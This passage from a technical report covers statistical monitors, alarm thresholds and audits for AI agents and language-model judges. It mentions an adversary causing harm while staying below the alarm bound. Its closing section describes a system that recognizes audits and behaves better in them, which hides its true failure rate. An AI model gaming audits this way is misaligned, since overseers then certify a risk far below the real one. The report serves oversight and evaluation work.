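The monitor's guarantee holds in every row, including the last, where almost a third of the finished runs are failures. Bounding the failure rate among finished runs requires labels for their outputs, as in Khosravi and Huo's selective gate.

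*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a deployment-level test. It uses the one-sided bet described earlier, with one verdict per run (safe or unsafe) and a reference rate of unsafe runs as the limit. After an alarm, the operator revokes the agent's permission to act.

An attacker can do some harm without setting off the alarm. The paper proves a limit on how far the number of unsafe runs before an alarm can exceed the number expected at the reference rate. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the planned number of runs. For 1,000 runs at a 5% level, it is about 40 runs or more.

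### How many false alarms are affordable

A 5% level is a convention, and it can be too high for a monitor to pay off. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail and $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches. If stopping a failing run saves an amount $s$ and stopping a good one costs $c$, the monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate $f$ satisfies

$$f<\frac{\pi\,d\,s}{(1-\pi)\,c}.$$

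With $d=40\%$ and $s=c$, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is 4.4% for an agent that fails 10% of the time and 0.8% for one that fails 2% of the time.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculated this in more detail for robots that stop and reset after an alarm. For one robot policy, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but the break-even false-alarm rate was only 1.0%. The monitor was set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and its actual rate on new runs was 7.25%. For a second policy, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.0%. Even with perfect detection of failures, the break-even rate would have been only about 2% to 3%. Part of the problem was that alarms came late. For the first policy, they came at step 133 on average in failing runs, compared with step 62 in successful ones.

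### E-valuator

Many run monitors rely on a *verifier*, a second model that scores the run after each step. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn these scores into a sequential test. The bettor's wealth after step $t$ is the likelihood ratio

$$M_t=\frac{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{run fails})}{p(\text{scores so far}\mid\text{run succeeds})}
=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1},$$

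where $g_t$ is the probability of success given the scores so far and $\pi_1$ is the share of all runs that succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time. If the scores lower its chance of success to 30%, the wealth is $(0.7/0.3)\times(0.6/0.4)=3.5$. If they lower it to 5%, the wealth is 28.5.

With the exact ratio, the bet would be fair on successful runs, and Ville's inequality would justify an alarm at 20 for a 5% level. But nobody knows $g_t$, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate it with a simple classifier for each step, and the bet may no longer be fair. They therefore set the alarm threshold from labelled runs:

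1. They split the labelled runs in half and train the classifiers on one half.
2. For each successful run in the other half, they record the highest value that $M_t$ reached.
3. They use one of the largest of these values as the threshold. A binomial calculation picks the one that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs will exceed.

This requires future runs to resemble the labelled ones. It also requires enough successful runs in the second half. With $n$ such runs, a usable threshold exists only if $(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta$; otherwise the method never raises an alarm. The same condition sets the minimum number of clean labels for a certificate.

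In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 90% of the target level and $\delta$ the remaining 10%. Setting the threshold for a 5% target then takes 116 successful runs, or about 400 labelled runs in total if 57% succeed, as on one set of mathematics problems. A 10% target takes about 170 labelled runs at the same success rate. Sadhuka and colleagues report that a few hundred labelled runs are enough and that results become noisier with 100. By their formula, 100 labelled runs would typically allow no alarms for targets below about 15%.

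They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three agents, calibrating on a fifth of the runs. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, at a target of 40%:

| Rule | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
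| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within its target on all six sets. The second rule, which used a randomized form of Ville's inequality, exceeded its target on four of them, so the calibrated threshold is essential. However, a 40% target is far too high for most uses.

Making the verifier's probabilities accurate doesn't solve the problem either. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which a verifier correctly assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest. An operator who stops every run with a chance of at most 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring 99% of runs produce about as many successes as the other 1%.

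The savings were less impressive than the detection rates. On the mathematics problems, stopping runs early used 84% of the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have used the same share of tokens and kept 84%. The best result on any set was 90% of the correct answers for 80% of the tokens, compared with 80% of the correct answers for random skipping.

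### One threshold on the raw score

A simpler monitor stops a run as soon as the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose this threshold from labelled runs in two ways. The first keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over possible calibration samples, and needs at least 19 good runs for a 5% target. The second gives a stronger guarantee by keeping the rate within the target for all but a small share of samples. If that share is also 5%, it needs at least 59 good runs for the same target. Schirmer and colleagues don't state how many labelled runs they used.

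They compared both versions with E-valuator on mathematics problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by a small Mistral model, which got 26% right. With matching guarantees, the single threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator and raised its alarms much earlier, about halfway through the solution. A version of E-valuator that relied only on Ville's inequality exceeded its targets of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model.

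These results seem to contradict those of Sadhuka and colleagues, in which a nearly identical method, a calibrated threshold on the raw score, did clearly worse than E-valuator. The two studies used different agents and verifiers, and a sequential test adds less when the verifier is better. They also measured speed differently. Schirmer and colleagues averaged the delay only over failures that a monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult failures late in the run looks slower. An operator with enough labelled runs can use them to compare both methods, since neither takes much computing.

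The verifier mattered more than the choice of test. In one experiment, the monitors checked for harmful text as a model wrote it. They caught nearly all of it with a verifier trained for that purpose, but less than 80% with a general safety classifier on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the Mistral model's own confidence cut the share of errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false-alarm target of 30%.

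The threshold can also limit missed failures instead of false alarms. This suits agents that can do serious damage, but it interrupts more good runs. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses in their test serves the same purpose.

*CURA* (2026) tested calibrated alarms on agents that operate a computer. The calibration used 290 successful runs, which the study divided 200 times into sets for fitting the monitor, choosing the threshold and testing it.

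| Target | Good runs stopped | Failing runs caught | Splits that exceeded the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% | 6.5% |

An anytime-valid version based on betting stopped 9.7% of good runs at a 10% target. It raised its alarms earlier but caught fewer failures.

### Learn then Bet

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the verifier with human-readable rules. Each rule combines simple conditions on the run so far, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions occurred in the last 50 steps". The monitor *fires* at a step if at least one rule holds. A language model proposed conditions, the researchers expanded them to 5,356, and a search program looked for the combination that best separated good runs from failing ones. The final monitor had seven rules built from ten conditions.

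A single firing doesn't stop the run, since good runs also contain errors. The bettor instead bets that the monitor fires more often than a reference rate $p$. Let $X_s$ be 1 if it fires at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. With a fixed stake $\lambda$, the wealth is

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p+p\,e^{\lambda}} .$$

In the experiment, $p$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ was about 0.328. Each step multiplied the wealth by 1.065 if the monitor fired and by 0.768 if it did not, so the wealth grew overall only if the monitor fired at more than about 81% of steps. The alarm threshold was a wealth of 100, which a run could reach no earlier than step 73.

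For this bet to limit false alarms, the monitor's average chance of firing, given the past at each step, must stay at or below $p$ throughout the monitoring period on all but a share $\varepsilon_0$ of good runs. With an alarm threshold of $1/\alpha$, the chance of stopping a good run is then at most $\varepsilon_0+\alpha$. The $\varepsilon_0$ term covers good runs that break this condition, and the $\alpha$ term covers false alarms that occur by chance on the rest.

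Chen and colleagues choose the rules and the reference rate from the same runs, without setting any aside for calibration. Their guarantee for new runs therefore needs two conditions:

- *Exchangeability*. Past and future good runs must be interchangeable, so that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution, and the same must hold for failing runs. The runs may depend on each other, but a change in the agent or its tasks can break this condition.
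- *Stability*. Exchanging training runs for similar ones must rarely change the monitor's average chance of firing by much, even when the monitor is refitted without the run in question. Otherwise the rules may have learned peculiarities of the training runs.

The test used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, and an agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. The researchers learned the rules from 180 recorded runs and applied them to the other 120, of which 22 had succeeded. The monitor stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34.46% of tokens. Among the runs it let finish, 21.59% succeeded, compared with 18.33% without the monitor.

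Precision rose, but the number of fixed bugs fell from 22 to 19. The agent still used 24% fewer tokens per fixed bug, and skipping tasks at random to save the same number of tokens would have lost about seven or eight fixes. A simple step limit would be a more demanding comparison than random skipping, because the monitor can't stop any run before step 73.

The monitor stopped 3 of 22 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 13.64%. This is slightly above the nominal target of 11%, the sum of $\varepsilon_0=10\%$ and $\alpha=1\%$. A monitor with a true rate of 11% would stop at least three of 22 good runs 44% of the time, so the difference isn't evidence of a fault. But 22 runs are also too few to confirm the target, since an exact 95% interval for the true rate extends from 2.9% to 34.9%.

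The 11% also leaves out the uncertainty from learning the rules. Only 34 of the training runs succeeded. By the paper's formula, a bound that holds for 95% of training samples can't be below about 27% with so few successes, even if the rules are perfectly stable. Operators who want a firm guarantee near 10% need many more successful runs.

Readable rules make errors easier to investigate. The monitor fired at each of the first 73 steps in two of the stopped runs, so their evidence was identical. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit that couldn't find the text it was meant to replace. In the other, the agent had changed the faulty setting at step 19 and was searching the documentation when the monitor stopped it. One of the rules still firing in the second run includes the condition that at least two tool errors occurred in the first 20 steps. Once met, this condition holds for the rest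 of the run, even if the agent has recovered.

### Auditing an agent with chosen test cases

Monitors that stop runs make it harder to judge the agent, because nobody learns how a stopped run would have ended. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using recorded runs. In live use, the operator can let a random tenth of flagged runs continue under supervision and count each one ten times, as in inverse-probability weighting.

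A random sample contains few cases from small groups, so auditors often choose each test case based on their suspicions and the previous results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* which conclusions such a search supports. They define a *failure mode* as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the traffic (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's risk is above the limit.

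At each step, the auditor picks a group that is at least this large, draws a random case from it and gets its label. The bettor bets that the risk in that group is above the limit. If the system has no failure mode, every bet is fair or unfavorable, however the auditor picks the group. If the bettor's wealth reaches 20, the auditor can therefore conclude, at a 5% error level, that a failure mode exists.

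This can take very few labels. Suppose the shop's agent gets every foreign request wrong, as in the earlier example. If the auditor suspects this and bets on a failure rate of 50% against the limit of 10%, each failure multiplies the wealth by five, so two labels are enough.

The case must be a random draw from the group. The hypothesis allows errors on individual cases, so an auditor can make almost any system fail by picking the hardest request. If the auditor writes the test cases, the result applies to cases like those, which may be rarer in real traffic than in the test.

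### What a passed audit certifies

An audit that finds no failure mode doesn't show that none exists. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis, that within a budget of $m$ cases the auditor's search will reach a point after which it picks only failing groups. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the system has passed this particular audit.

They prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before case $m$. Until then, a search that is about to find a failure mode can look exactly like one that never will. The bettor therefore starts betting on good performance only at case $m$, which was the 40th in their main experiments. With a limit of 15%, the wealth then takes 19 labels to reach 20 even if every answer is flawless, so the earliest possible pass is at case 58.

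A pass certifies the whole system only if the search is sure to settle on a failing group whenever one exists, and then only as the budget grows without limit. Systems with a failure mode often passed when the search strategy was weak. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake such passes for proof of robustness.

Their first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated a model that was weak in chemistry. Each audit could use at most 250 cases. An auditor that knew the weak group from the start could detect the weakness in 15 to 25 cases. Among the automated auditors that had to find the group themselves, the most successful one adjusted its bet to the observed failure rate. It also divided its initial wealth among many possible starting times, as in the restarts with shrinking amounts described earlier.

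The second experiment audited a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' living conditions from clinical notes. The dataset had 2,268 labelled answers in 28 categories, and each audit could use at most 400 cases. The system agreed with human experts on 88% of answers, but agreement was below the required 83% in 11 categories and as low as 58% in one. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being told which they were, and the same betting method again found failure modes most often. Some audits in the study reached a conclusion after about 20 cases.

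This system would have met the 83% requirement on average and still failed the audit. An operator may need both kinds of evidence, but the auditor's cases are not a random sample. If the shop uses its 50 daily reviews for its certificate, an audit needs separate labels.

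## When the guarantee does not hold

The proofs behind these certificates are sound, so apart from the permitted chance of error, a certificate is wrong only when one of its assumptions is false. In that case, collecting more labels seldom helps and often makes the wrong answer more precise.

### When reviewers see only some of the cases

Suppose the shop's reviewers check only requests that led to a complaint. Customers complain when the model wrongly refuses a refund, but seldom when it wrongly pays one. If the model wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 requests and wrongly pays 110, its risk is 13%, but nearly all the errors that reviewers find are refusals. An update that fixed the refusals would bring the observed error rate close to zero, but the true risk would still be 11%, which is above the limit. The bound from these labels would hold only for requests that led to a complaint.

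Reserving part of the review budget for random audits fixes this. Suppose the shop gets 20 complaints a day, reviews them all, and spends its other 30 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 980 requests. In one week, reviewers find 84 errors among the 140 complaint cases and 6 among the 210 random ones. Reviewers checked every complaint case, so these cases add exactly 84 errors to the week's 7,000 decisions, or 1.2 percentage points. For the other requests, an exact 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.6%. Together, the two groups give an upper bound just under 7% for the whole week, and the gate can open. The plain average of all 350 labels is 26%, which would wrongly suggest a serious problem because complaint cases are only 2% of the traffic but 40% of the labels.

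An operator who wants to choose more of the records for review can combine targeted and random selection. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* selects each record partly by how much the answer is expected to matter and partly at random, then corrects for the targeting with inverse-probability weighting. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, this method needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points. The working-prior method described earlier, which draws records uniformly, needed 4,021.

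### When the labels are wrong

All the bounds so far treat the reviewer's verdict as the truth. Let $m$ be the share of failures that reviewers miss and $f$ the share of good outputs that they wrongly mark as failures. If the true risk is $r$, the observed failure rate is

$$p=(1-m)\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

If reviewers miss 40% of failures and never flag a good output, a certified observed failure rate of 5% allows a true failure rate of $0.05/0.6$, or about 8.3%.

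A miss rate of 40% is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations and agreed on 90% of them. The first reader flagged 15 conversations as defective and the second flagged nine, with eight in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. By these counts, the second reader missed six or seven of 15 defects. The counts exclude any defects that both readers missed.

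Solving the equation for $r$ gives

$$r=\frac{p-f}{1-m-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. A gate doesn't need the full formula, because false flags can only raise the observed rate. So $r\le p/(1-m)$ for any $f$, and the operator has to know only the miss rate $m$.

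Reviewers who miss failures delay an alarm, and reviewers who mark good decisions as failures can cause a false one. If reviewers catch every failure but wrongly fail 3% of good decisions, a model with a true risk of 8% has an observed failure rate of 10.8%. With a limit of 10%, the alarm will eventually go off.

### When the miss rate is itself uncertain

An operator can measure the miss rate by slipping known failures into the review queue. Suppose the shop's reviewers miss 20 of 50. The exact 97.5% upper bound on their miss rate is then 54.8%. The operator splits the 5% error level in half, using one half for this bound and the other for the certificate on the observed rate. If the certificate gives $U_t=5\%$, the corrected bound is

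$$r\ \le\ \frac{U_t}{1-m_U}=\frac{0.05}{1-0.548}\approx 11.1\%.$$

With 200 planted failures and 80 missed, the corrected certificate would be 9.5%. The operator computes $m_U$ only once, so an ordinary bound is enough, and the corrected certificate is anytime-valid if $U_t$ is. The planted failures must be as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the missed failures look like.

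Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct the limit instead of the bound. If a judge misses a share $m$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good decisions, a limit of $\tau$ on the true failure rate becomes a limit of $f+(1-m-f)\,\tau$ on the share of decisions the judge flags, minus a margin for the uncertainty in $m$ and $f$. Suppose the shop has 500 human-labelled decisions, including 50 failures, and on these its judge catches 60% of failures and flags 2% of good decisions. The 10% limit becomes 7.8%. If the judge then grades 10,000 other decisions, the margin lowers the threshold to 6.2%, which corresponds to a true risk of 7.3%. Over 90% of the variance behind this margin comes from the 500 human labels, so having the judge grade more decisions would hardly reduce it. The formula is for a single planned test, and Feng and colleagues accept that it detects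 less than prediction-powered methods do, but it shows how accurate a judge has to be.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when $1-m-f$ is small. The ordering agent is an extreme case. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch. Because the check caught none of them, the lower bound on its catch rate is 0, and dividing by it gives no bound on the risk.

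Using the judge's notes and scores in the check's pass/fail verdict might have prevented much of this. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the verdict depended only on whether the agent crashed, failed to respond or broke a hard-coded rule. These numbers come from one company's agent and from generated conversations that over-represented difficult cases.

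Every correction also assumes that the miss rate is the same on current traffic as in the test that measured it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review items and carried their uncertainty into the final estimate by resampling 10,000 times. It lists as a limitation that the rates might differ across the full set of 65,704 pairs. A model update is a likely cause of such a difference. If the update removes the obvious failures and leaves the subtle ones, the miss rate rises while the observed failure rate falls.

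### A monitor that fired in every run

The bet against a fixed limit tolerates dependent losses, but other monitors test stricter hypotheses, which dependence alone can make false.

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested such a monitor on five public data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Three pretrained models forecast the next 96 steps of each stream, and a small program called an adapter corrected the forecasts as true values arrived. At each step, the monitor bet that the latest error score would rank unusually high among up to 250 earlier ones. When the wealth reached 20, the adapter changed how it learned for 50 steps and the bet started again.

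The monitor raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms in each of the 135 runs on uncorrupted data. If the hypothesis it tests had been true, the textbook guarantee would have allowed alarms in about seven runs. On the weather stream, the adapter's response to the alarms amplified a brief disturbance. With one forecasting model, the final average error rose from 0.36 to around 3. With the other two, the errors grew so large that a safety limit ended all six runs.

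### Which hypothesis was false

The monitor tested whether the error scores were exchangeable, meaning that their order carried no information, rather than whether the risk was within a limit. Each step produced a new forecast covering 96 steps, so consecutive scores shared 95 of their 96 true values, and one unusual value affected 96 scores in a row.

In a follow-up, *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this overlap is enough to break exchangeability. In an idealized case with independent noise, scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$, which falls to 0 at 96 steps. Exchangeable scores would have the same correlation at every distance. The monitor therefore correctly rejected the hypothesis of exchangeability, and Ville's inequality, which limits only false rejections, still holds. The mistake was to treat each rejection as a sign of harmful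 change.

A simulation of forecast errors without any drift isolated the effect of overlapping noise. The textbook version of the monitor raised an alarm in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when the noise overlapped.

Using only forecasts 96 steps apart removes the overlap. In replays of the real streams, this cut the share of replays with an alarm from about two thirds to 3–4%. But a live version still raised an alarm in 10 or 11 of 45 runs, so overlap wasn't the only cause of the alarms. The monitor also raised an alarm in all 45 runs when it tracked the forecasting models' own errors, without any adapter. The streams were "uncorrupted" only in that the researchers had added no errors, and real weather and traffic change over time. Spacing out the scores also made the live monitor slow. After a lasting artificial shift, its median time to the first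 alarm ranged from 640 to 8,437 steps, depending on the setting.

Changing the detector didn't help. E-detectors that used the same evidence raised alarms in every run. So did the follow-up's configuration of *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a method that reweights past data to account for changes in the inputs.

The shop could make the same mistake with a bet against its 10% limit if it entered the latest seven-day error rate each day as a new observation. Suppose the true risk is exactly 10%, but the past week's average happens to be 14%. Tomorrow's average will include six of those seven days, so its expected value is about 13.4%. The bet is then favorable even though the risk never exceeded the limit. Entering each label only once avoids this, as does drawing a random sample from a finished window.

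### Control runs

Han and Qu recommend that anyone claiming an anytime-valid guarantee publish the raw number of alarms on clean data, measure dependence, and run the deployed program on artificial data for which the hypothesis is true. In their own control with independent scores, the monitor fired in at most one of 60 runs, so the program itself did not cause the alarms.

A second control ran the whole system, including the adapter, on artificial data without drift, and the alarm fired in all 60 runs. The follow-up traced this to the adapter's noise estimate, which was still settling when monitoring began. When the warm-up was 2,000 steps instead of 500, the alarm never fired. The first control could not have revealed this problem because it left out the adapter.

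The shop could generate random verdicts with a failure rate of exactly 10% and feed them through its monitoring program, one simulated year at a time. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% takes 59 simulated years without an alarm, for the same reason that certifying a risk of 5% takes 59 labels without a failure. With one alarm in 60 years, the rate could still be as high as 7.7%. Simulated years take little computing time, so the shop can run many more than 60. It could then replay its real labels in their original order and in many random orders. If the alarm goes off in the original order but rarely in the random ones, the timing of the failures matters, and the operator should look for drift or dependence.

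### Many certificates at once

Suppose the shop runs a separate alarm for each of 20 customer groups, all at a 5% error level. If the groups are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. Splitting the 5% equally among the groups limits that chance to 5%, but raises each group's threshold from 20 to 400. By the general rule, this doubles the labels needed per group. Labeling each group separately has a larger effect, multiplying the total by 20, so detecting the same rise in any group takes about 40 times as many labels as a single alarm.

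The shop can avoid the split if it launches its model only when all 20 groups have passed. Each test can then use the full 5%, because a wrong launch requires every group that is over the limit to pass, and the chance of that is at most 5% for any one of them. With a limit of 5%, each group needs 59 clean labels instead of 117. The split is still necessary if each group's gate opens separately.

For alarms, an operator can pool the evidence across groups and test whether all of them are within the limit. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining the bettors' wealth. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, uses only the largest wealth and raises the threshold. The alternatives use the average, the product, or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows two invented cases with ten groups and an error level of 5%.

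| Wealth in the ten groups | Largest (needs 200) | Average (needs 20) | Product (needs 20) | Balanced (needs 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in every group | 2 | 2 | 1,024 | 513 |
| 1,000 in one group, 0.5 in the others | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 51 |

The product detects a weak problem that affects every group, and the other two simple rules detect a strong problem in one group. The balanced test detects both. Bharti and colleagues prove that, in either situation, its average stopping time has an upper bound close to that of the better method.

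In simulations with 250 streams, the product and balanced tests detected a problem within about 50 steps when three quarters of the streams had one, and the other tests took longer. When only a few streams had a problem, the product test still hadn't detected it after 1,000 steps. The results were similar for a medical image model tested on ten types of image. Its predictions were clearly biased for eight of them, and the product and balanced tests were fastest. After the researchers corrected the predictions for all types but one, the largest-wealth and average tests were fastest, with the balanced test close behind.

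These experiments tested whether each stream's average error was zero, and the product works better for that test than for a risk limit. At the shop, a healthy group is usually well below the limit, so a constant bet against it keeps losing. A single such group could drag the product almost to zero, while the average can lose at most that group's share. The product also fails if one request belongs to two groups, because the same failure then counts twice. For risk limits, the average seems safer unless the bettor stakes nothing on healthy groups.

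A global alarm doesn't show which group has the problem. To identify that group with the same confidence, the operator still needs the group's own wealth to reach the higher threshold.

Comparing groups raises similar difficulties. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested whether the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions was within a tolerance. When the gap was close to the tolerance, the audits often ended without a verdict. Audits restricted to people who should have received a positive decision needed more samples, partly because there were fewer of them to sample. The study's stopping thresholds are practical rules without an exact guarantee.

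### Rare, severe errors

Suppose a wrong refund usually costs the shop $20, but in one request in 10,000 the model sends $50,000 to a fraudster. At an error rate of 6%, ordinary mistakes cost $1.20 per request on average, and the rare large ones cost $5. A loss of 0 or 1 counts both kinds of mistake equally. Also, a week's 350 labels contain none of the large mistakes 97% of the time.

Measuring the loss in money reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. To keep the loss between 0 and 1, the operator must divide it by $50,000, so an ordinary mistake scores 0.0004. Even if 350 labels contain no severe errors, such errors could still occur in 0.85% of requests, which would cost more than $400 per request on average. No bound can rule this out without further assumptions. The operator can set a separate limit for severe errors and collect the thousands of labels it requires, or cap payments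 so that such errors can't happen.

If the loss has no upper limit, the bounds in this report's earlier examples don't apply. On Han and Qu's weather stream, the average squared error stayed near 0.0002 for about 18,400 steps. Soon after, one forecasting model's squared error reached about 9,800 at a single step, even without interference from the monitor.

An error rate can also be the wrong quantity to certify. The Kenyan wildlife records help determine conservation payments, which depend on a species diversity score. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the records, while confusing two common species barely changes the score. Before experts corrected the labels, the score was 8.16, which is 65% higher than the corrected value of 4.94. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* therefore constructs the confidence sequence for the diversity score.

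### Systems that behave differently when audited

Random sampling works only if the system's behavior doesn't depend on whether reviewers will check the output. Suppose the shop tests its model with made-up requests from a test account. The model gets 1% of these wrong but 20% of real requests, perhaps because it responds differently to that account. More test requests would then tighten the bound around 1%.

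The shop can prevent this by drawing its sample from a log of real decisions that the model can't alter. If the shop draws Tuesday's sample on Wednesday, the model's decisions on Tuesday can't depend on which requests are sampled. This still doesn't help if the model behaves well only while reviewers are active, or if its bad decisions look right to them.

A system that recognizes when it is being audited can make its failure rate look lower than it is, as missed failures do. If it recognizes a share $g$ of its audits and never fails in those, the observed rate is $(1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is the true rate. With $g=80\%$, a certified rate of 5% allows a true rate of 25%. Planted failures can't measure $g$, because they test the reviewers and not the system. The operator needs evidence from outside the audit, such as bank records of disputed payments, and limits on what the system can do when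 nobody is checking.
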